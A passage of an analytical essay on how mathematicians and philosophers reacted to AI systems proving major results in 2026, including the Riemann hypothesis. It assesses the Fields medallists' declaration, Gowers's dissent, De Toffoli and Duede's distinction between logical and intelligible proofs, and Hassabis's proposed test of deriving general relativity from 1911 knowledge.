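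The declaration also appears to echo his wording. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) quotes him saying that mathematics exists only in a living community that "breathes life into ideas both old and new". The medallists fear that mass production will destroy fertile ground "instead of breathing life into new ideas".

The medallists' standard therefore predates September 2026, but people who cite Thurston's essay often leave out why he wrote it. According to *Mathematical Illustration* (2026), he was defending his own work against Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised speculative mathematics and used one of his great results as an example. He had explained the ideas but never fully published the proof. Thurston used the standard to defend understanding that came without a complete proof, and the medallists now use it to criticise complete proofs that don't bring understanding.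 Thurston's essay did not settle the matter. Jaffe and Quinn replied in *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”* that understanding comes on many levels, and that a mathematician of his extraordinary power should be careful about generalising from his own experience.

Thurston's essay also can't show what the 25 signatories believed before machines succeeded. There is some evidence for a few of them. Universiteit Leiden (2026) reports that Peter Scholze praised the earlier Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics, from June 2026. Harris (2026), who helped write that declaration but isn't one of the 25, explained it the same month in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, which calls expanding human understanding the subject's "primary goal". June was after the Olympiad medals but before the autumn's proofs. For most of the signatories, the right verdict is "unknown"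 until someone finds an earlier statement.

### A Fields medallist who didn't sign

Timothy Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, agreed with much of the declaration but disagreed about the goal. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum between mathematicians who value understanding as a means of solving problems and those who value problems as a means of understanding. He had said this in an essay a quarter of a century earlier, and he doesn't want to tell a large part of the profession, himself included, that their temperament is wrong.

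His position is consistent, and it exposes a weakness in the declaration, which presents one end of the spectrum as the aim of the whole subject. He also concedes that one of the main reasons for his own group's work has gone. The group, in Cambridge, had been trying to get computers to prove interesting theorems by studying how people do it, and he writes that language models can now "clearly do it" without the insights from that research.

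### What mathematics is for and what machines can do

A teacher who sets essays so that pupils learn to think can reasonably object when a pupil hands in one written by a machine, even if the essay is excellent. The objection is about the purpose of the exercise, so the teacher can't use it to argue that the machine writes badly. Similarly, the medallists may be right about what mathematics is for, but their argument isn't evidence about the limits of AI.

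The two claims are connected in one way. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that understanding and usefulness can't be separated, because people who lack understanding can't work out what they need to know. If so, correct but unexplained answers will be less useful than they look. The Riemann proof is a partial counterexample, because it immediately turned hundreds of conditional results into theorems, though nobody had understood it. Cohn could reply that people needed a great deal of understanding to prove those conditional results, which is true, but they could benefit from this answer without understanding where it came from.

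*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) includes a reply to the declaration by M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich. He agrees that understanding matters most, but points out that universities and journals have long rewarded people for producing results. He says it would be strange to build such institutions and then blame machines for being efficient. This is a fair way to hold people and machines to the same standard. A department that counts theorems when hiring can't declare them only a proxy just because a machine has proved one, unless it also changes how it hires.

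Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind wrote the other reply. He notes that standards of proof have changed before. He also notes that mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, although its proof covers thousands of pages and nobody can fully absorb it. He then suggests that some celebrated problems may turn out "not to be especially difficult in the age of AI".

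This comes from someone at an AI company, and it is close to the AI effect, in which a task looks less demanding once a machine has done it. Nguyen's evidence supports only the view that machines with enough computing power can do what people thought required exceptional ingenuity. That could mean that the problems need less ingenuity than people believed, or that the machines have some. He doesn't say how to tell which is true.

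People on each side have something to gain or lose. András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician writing in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), admits that he and his colleagues fear for their jobs, and thinks that many recent statements confuse this fear with the aims of research. He may be right about some of them. But that fear wouldn't explain Thurston's essay, which appeared at a time when computers didn't threaten geometers' jobs.

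### Whether an unreadable proof solves the problem

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further than the medallists. In *After Math* (2026), they reject the statement that AI "really did solve a problem in mathematics". They distinguish logical proofs, which a machine can check, from intelligible proofs, which mathematicians can understand and build on. Until recently a proof was usually both, because nobody could produce a very complicated logical proof without understanding the ideas behind it. De Toffoli and Duede accept that OpenAI's Lean proof about fluids makes the result certain, but they call it an answer and not yet a solution.

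They have some support from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each of seven famous problems, including Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. They quote its explanation that a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding". The institute hasn't decided whether Alpöge should get the money. Forshaw reports that its president told the BBC the rules date from "a pre-AI era". The decision about the prize won't affect whether the theorem is true.

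The weakest part of De Toffoli and Duede's argument is their use of "solve". Mathematicians, even those who disliked the method, ordinarily say that Appel and Haken solved the four-colour problem. De Toffoli and Duede could deny this, and they would then be holding people and machines to the same standard. But they would be giving "solve" a narrower meaning than usual, which would make "AI hasn't solved it" true without identifying anything the machine failed to do.

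After the Riemann proof, De Toffoli and Duede were open about wanting a change. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they say that many people regard formal proofs as the gold standard, and that the flood of them from AI might lead mathematicians to "articulate a new ideal". Proposing a new ideal because machines have met the old one is moving the goalposts. The move may be a good one, since they give Thurston's reason for it and unreadable proofs are a real problem. But the triumph was not empty, because hundreds of theorems no longer depend on assuming the Riemann hypothesis.

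De Toffoli and Duede's complaint could also stop applying if somebody condenses Alpöge's proof into a few hundred readable pages, since the proof would then be intelligible. It would help to know now whether they would then say that the AI had solved the problem after all, or that the credit belonged only to the people who explained it.

### A limit that someone can check

We can compare this with a report from the day before the Riemann announcement. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, described the search for unusual elliptic curves. Elliptic curves have equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and some pass through infinitely many points whose coordinates are both fractions. The rank of a curve is, roughly, how many independent starting points you need to generate all of these points. Most curves have rank 0 or 1.

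In 2024 the record was a curve of rank at least 29. In August 2026 Alpöge and the engineer Ava Howell announced curves of rank 30 and 31, and searchers have since found three of rank at least 32. One searcher estimates that he and others have gone through about ten billion billion curves. Bischoff, in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*, stresses that Claude took days to beat a record that had taken people years. Quanta adds that every new record used a technique the mathematician Noam Elkies invented in 2006.

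Quanta then names something AI hasn't done. Nobody knows whether ranks can grow without limit, and one of the searchers thinks answering this would take a "genuine new idea". Another had half expected new records every week, which would have suggested that someone had a secret method for making ranks as high as they liked, but the records didn't come. Quanta describes this limit of AI well, because it identifies a particular missing result and the evidence that would reveal it.

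The headline's phrase "AI's current limits" is a little unfair. People don't have the idea either, and the human record-holders used Elkies's technique, as the machines did. The example therefore shows a limit of everyone's knowledge, not a gap between people and machines. It is also weak evidence about other problems, as Alpöge's announcement showed the next day.

Given all these results, the claim that machines don't reason at all would be much harder to defend than Quanta's point. Even De Toffoli and Duede don't make it. A critic would have to explain how a system produces a correct proof that no one has seen before, or predict which open problems it will fail to solve. Saying that it only recombines text does neither. Mathematicians also recombine techniques they have read about, and nobody says this stops them from reasoning.

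### How far the proofs should change anyone's mind

Passing a very hard test can be nearly sufficient to show an ability, even if failing it is almost no evidence against that ability. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is such a test, because even a system with great mathematical ability would probably fail. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a system with that ability would succeed one time in ten, and a system that only imitates mathematics one time in a thousand. Someone who gave a system a 10% chance of having the ability should move to about 92% after a success, but only to about 9% after a failure.

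This judgement applies to mathematical ability, not to intelligence in general. Each of the autumn's problems had a precise statement and a proof that software could check, so developers could let a system try repeatedly and keep what worked. Few jobs allow this, so the four proofs are much weaker evidence that a system can write a novel or advise a client in trouble than that it can prove the next theorem.

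Yates expects the Riemann proof to be remembered as the point when machines became better than people at what may be the hardest kind of thinking. He may well be right about proving theorems. But famous successes don't show how many problems the same systems tried and failed to solve. A fixed set of research questions like First Proof gives a better idea of the success rate, and somebody should repeat it with the autumn's models. Finding good questions and new concepts, which Bessis considers the hard part, would need a separate test.

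### General relativity from what people knew in 1911

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of that kind. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that he expects AGI, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. His test is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

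A pass would be remarkable because the system would have to invent general relativity, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time, and not just prove a statement it was given. Nobody had stated the theory in 1911, but its main ingredients existed. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Testers could check whether the system's equations explain Mercury's motion, as Einstein's do.

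The conditions would be hard to enforce. A scan of a 1905 textbook might come from a later edition whose preface mentions Einstein's theory. The testers also know the answer, so an innocent instruction such as "consider whether space could be curved" would give away much of it. They would have to settle the instructions, the number of attempts and the judges beforehand, and search the training text for anything written after 1911.

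A system's failure to discover general relativity from pre-1911 text would mean very little. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train today's models, so the system might fail because it had too little to learn from. A capable system might also miss a single discovery by bad luck. Testing a dozen discoveries from different years, with a separate cut-off for each, would give a success rate instead of a single result.

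Ordinary people would certainly fail this test, and so would nearly all physicists. Einstein needed about eight years, with help from a mathematician friend. Hassabis could consistently reply that the full range of human abilities includes Einstein's, but that compares one machine with the best humanity has ever produced, and a machine that failed could still match almost everyone alive. The test would be excellent for measuring scientific invention, but if human-level intelligence required passing it, most humans would lack human-level intelligence too.

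### A verdict on each reaction

| Reaction | Is the criterion older than the results? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fields medallists: solving is a proxy for understanding | Yes, since at least 1994, though unknown for most signatories | A claim about purpose that accepts what machines can do, but overstates mathematicians' agreement |
| Gowers: solving and understanding can each be the goal | Yes, about 25 years old | Held steady |
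| De Toffoli and Duede: an unreadable proof isn't a solution | In part, since the reason is old but the "new ideal" isn't | Moved, openly and with an argument |
| Nguyen: famous problems may not be especially difficult | Unknown | Reclassification without enough evidence |
| Quanta: nobody has the new idea needed to settle how high ranks can go | Not a criterion for intelligence | A specific limit that people share |
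| Yates: AI has overtaken humans at the hardest mental work | Unknown | Plausible for proving theorems, unproven for the rest of mathematics |
| Hassabis: derive general relativity from 1911 knowledge | Not yet tried | Nearly sufficient for scientific invention, unfair as a necessary test |
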